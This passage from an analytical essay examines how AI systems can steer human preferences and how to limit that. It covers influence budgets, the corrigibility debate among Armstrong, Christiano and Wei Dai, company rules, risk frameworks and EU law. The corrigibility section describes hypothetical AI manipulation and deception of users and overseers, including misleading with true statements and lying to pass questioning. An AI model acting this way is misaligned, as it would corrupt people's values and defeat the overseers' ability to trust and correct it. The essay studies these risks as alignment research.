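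But if he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a strength in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes it didn't try to cause. The same behavior is less attractive in Bob's case. A system that took his current preferences as given would have no reason to convert him, but if a friend converted him, it would show him conspiracy theories every day, even though he would recover if left alone.

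The method also permits harmful side effects. If the angry video had earned 5 clicks immediately, the system would have shown it anyway, and the viewer would have become just as angry. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if people are "stable", meaning that an AI that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to harm them by accident. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut even if you use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live among many competing influences. But they also say that the content a person finds most interesting might be what would radicalise him.

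They tested three versions of the method on the toy news site that Krueger and colleagues built. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, because readers in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Krueger's remedy, moving the learning systems between copies of the site, looked effective at first but eventually led to more drift because it made the recommender more accurate.

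Applying the method to real people would be much harder. Designers would have to decide which parts of a person the AI shouldn't use as a means, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. They would also need to know how the person's preferences would have developed under the default. Experiments alone can't establish this beyond a single step, so designers would have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

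### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would let an AI influence people within limits. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being, but only through policies that meet several constraints. It must not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, or increase the factual errors her preferences depend on. In retrospect, she should endorse how things went. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

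The most distinctive constraint is a budget for influence. Let d(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences she can be expected to have with the AI and those she would have under some comparison policy. The AI must satisfy

Σ d(t) ≤ B and d(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is the total budget and δ is the limit at each step. Suppose a woman would otherwise value obedience at 3 out of 10, and an AI moves her to 4 and keeps her there. It then uses 1 point of the budget every month, so a budget of 12 would last a year. If δ is 1, the AI also couldn't lead her from 3 to 8 by getting her agreement to one point at a time, because the second step would put her 2 points from the comparison.

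In Kanwal and Tran's formulas, δ limits the distance from the comparison, although they intend it to limit the speed of change. The formulas would allow a jump of one point overnight but not a drift of 1.1 points over ten years. They also compare only averages. If an AI had an even chance of moving someone from 5 to 0 or to 10, the average would stay at 5 and the measured distance would be zero, even though the person would certainly become an extremist.

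The choice of comparison matters as much as it does for recommenders. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right standard for an AI tutor may be a human tutor, since children are supposed to change at school. They also concede that how people would develop without the AI is a poor standard when that development involves addiction or violence. They present their framework as a sketch, with no experiments and no values for B or δ. They suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system becomes more persistent, personal and influential, which would at least help regulators decide where to start.

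A simpler proposal is that influence between people and AI should be symmetric, so that an AI may change people only as much as they can change it. In the equations by Tomašev and colleagues, this means the user's rate of change α must not exceed the assistant's rate λ. A chatbot that always wins arguments with users and never learns from them would fail this test. But if both sides change at equal rates, their values converge halfway between where they started, which is still bad for humanity if the AI wants only paperclips. Users can also talk an easily influenced AI out of its safety rules.

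### Keeping the user in control

Some researchers hope to build AI that, like a good adviser, can influence someone a great deal without taking over her decisions. They call such an AI corrigible, which roughly means that it helps its user and keeps her in control. Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) compares the AI to a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change his decision by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top.

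An honest valet would choose a representative selection, perhaps after asking what the billionaire cares about. Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Whether the valet should coax him is hard to say. Or suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then. It is also unclear which version of him the valet should keep in control.

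The problem gets worse if he wants to give the money to charity and has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. Almost anything the valet tells him will shape those ideas. Armstrong accepts that designers could teach an AI to avoid obvious abuses such as threats and slanted information. But if it could convince anybody of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation, a list of forbidden methods would be useless. He concludes that strong corrigibility requires judging the effect of the AI's influence on people, which means working out most of what they value. An AI that had done this could pursue those values directly.

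Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had made corrigibility central to his plans, replied that designers could look at what the AI is trying to do. He doesn't want an AI to steer him toward a value without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. So he would ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it said it wanted him to believe something, he could tell it to stop. If it lied, he could ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. To keep deceiving him, it would need an elaborate set of lies, and Christiano thinks such an AI would clearly differ from an honest one.

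Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead too. The valet could truthfully say that he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will. Wei Dai, who wrote the Dr Evil story, described a harder case, in which the AI hides nothing. It tells Christiano that he may be wrong about some value and offers to present the main arguments on both sides. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to be clear also make it very convincing. Christiano could question it for hours, get honest answers, and still end up with the wrong value.

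Wei Dai also asked whether the AI should answer to the user as she was at the start or as she is now. Christiano chose the present user, because only then will the AI tend to correct its own mistakes when she points them out. But the AI can change what she would count as a mistake. Wei Dai worried that small errors about how she wants her values to develop could compound, especially since most people have only a vague idea of how they want to change.

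Christiano accepted that corrigibility doesn't solve these problems, though he considered them less urgent than getting AI to try to help people at all. He wanted people to be no worse off than if they had reflected without AI, and didn't expect to eliminate moral error. He also thought compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties may already have changed people's values more than AI will, and in ways they never endorsed. Wei Dai replied that he was asking only for AI that is as good at moral philosophy as at persuasion, not for perfection.

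Christiano's test is promising against an AI that deliberately steers people, provided engineers can get honest answers from it. The test does little against influence that nobody intends. A harmful system might pass. For example, the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues would probably have answered that it was helping.

Armstrong still thinks weaker forms of corrigibility are useful. At best, he writes, they could turn manipulation into a random walk instead of a process with a goal. A random walk could move people much less. A hundred one-point nudges in the same direction move someone 100 points, while a hundred in random directions typically leave her about 10 points from where she began.

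### Company rules on manipulation

AI companies have written rules against manipulation. In February 2025, OpenAI said its models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, adds a commitment not to let the models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The commitment covers the company's customers as well as the models.

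According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the same version added a section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly concern teenagers, how models handle false premises, and how models describe their own limits. The notes mention no change to the commitment on manipulation.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its section on honesty, quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, treats non-manipulation as part of honesty, and describes honesty as even more important for Claude than for a person because of Claude's influence on society. Under this standard, Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound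 arguments and relevant appeals to emotion, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing is a warning sign. Like Christiano's test, this check works better for deliberate steering than for a bias Claude doesn't know it has.

These rules are much better evidence of what the companies want than of what their models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a public framework for model behaviour. OpenAI says the Spec is partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its ChatGPT models to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Teasers are a minor fault, but the update shows that a released model can have habits that its makers then need to remove.

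The study by Sharma and colleagues is more direct evidence about Claude, since it found some conversations in which users handed moral judgements over to the model. But its main sample dates from December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so it can't show whether the constitution has helped. Someone, preferably from outside Anthropic, would have to repeat the measurements on later models to test that.

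Written rules also leave a model's owner in charge. Users and businesses that build on OpenAI's models can't override the top level of its rules in a conversation, but OpenAI can rewrite those rules. Publishing them lets outsiders notice if it does. Publication helps less if a company trains a model to do something its public rules don't mention.

### Risk frameworks and the law

Companies also publish risk frameworks, which describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, and reserved the highest risk level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and left it to the Model Spec, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation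 to its framework in September 2025. The addition covered models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

A threshold like Google DeepMind's could catch a model that swings an election, but it would probably miss one that slowly makes people less curious. It also needs a good test, and nobody knows how to use a 13-point shift in opinion after one conversation to estimate the harm a model could do over several years.

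Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. This ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The article separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

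A chatbot that tricked a lonely man into giving away his savings would be a fairly clear violation. An AI tutor that left children a little less interested in open questions each year would be a much harder case. The damage would not show in any single decision, the tutor would not have deceived anyone, and a court might not accept a loss of curiosity as significant harm. Legislators could lower the threshold for harm, but a law that covered every lasting influence on children would also cover good teaching.

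### Many systems and limits on their owners

Another safeguard is for people to use several AI systems that are controlled independently. No single system can then shape everybody's values, and disagreement between systems can alert users to a problem. For example, a woman who asks three assistants whether to leave her partner and gets three different answers has a reason to think the question through herself.

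Asking several assistants works only if they make different mistakes, and Cheng and colleagues measured flattery in more than one product. If every company trains its models on ratings from users who like to hear that they are right, all the assistants may flatter the user. Competition can even make this worse, since a company whose assistant flatters less may lose customers.

Limits on an AI's owners could help when, for example, a government ministry uses an obedient AI to teach children obedience. A country could require owners to publish the standing instructions they give a model, let outside inspectors compare what the model tells different groups of users, and protect employees who report secret changes. These rules would make it harder for the ministry to have its AI praise obedience only to receptive children. But a government that controls the inspectors can exempt itself, so the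 rules also depend on courts, journalists or foreign rivals that it doesn't control.

Developers could also decide not to build highly persuasive systems. They can't easily remove the ability to persuade, because an AI that knows a lot and explains it well will usually be persuasive. But they can avoid training a model specifically to persuade. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, such training made even a small model much more persuasive. Developers could also limit a system to short messages written at human speed, which eliminated the AI's lead over elite debaters. But the system would then give people far fewer facts, which would be a loss to anyone who wanted to learn. And since the small model was freely available, restrictions on the largest companies wouldn't stop a campaign from training its own persuasive model.

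### A long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time considering what to do with the future before making any irreversible choice. They call this the long reflection. It would give people time to notice bad influence from AI before they make such a choice because of it, though it wouldn't prevent the influence. For example, it would rule out giving a superintelligence a fixed goal the year after building it.

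Nobody has tried anything like this, so there is no evidence that it would work. Robin Hanson objects that preventing everyone from making drastic changes for so long would take a powerful world government. Waiting also has irreversible effects, because people die and children grow up during the delay. If companies were creating digital workers by the billion, postponing a decision about the workers' rights would leave them without rights in the meantime.

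In an exchange with Wei Dai about Armstrong's essay, Christiano expected a good AI to be cautious about irreversible commitments, just as people would be. Wei Dai doubted that caution about values would work if everything else was advancing very quickly. A country that paused to think might find that a rival had already used the new technology to settle the question.

The people doing the reflecting would presumably also want AI to summarise arguments, find mistakes and explain what earlier generations had thought. Over a century, even a small bias in its answers could affect their conclusions. Without it, they would think more slowly and might miss errors that it would have found. They might instead divide into groups, some with AI advisers and some without, and compare their conclusions. This would help them detect the advisers' influence, as long as the groups didn't talk to each other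 too much. But if the ministry had educated everyone before the reflection began, all the groups might agree for two hundred years that obedience was the highest good.
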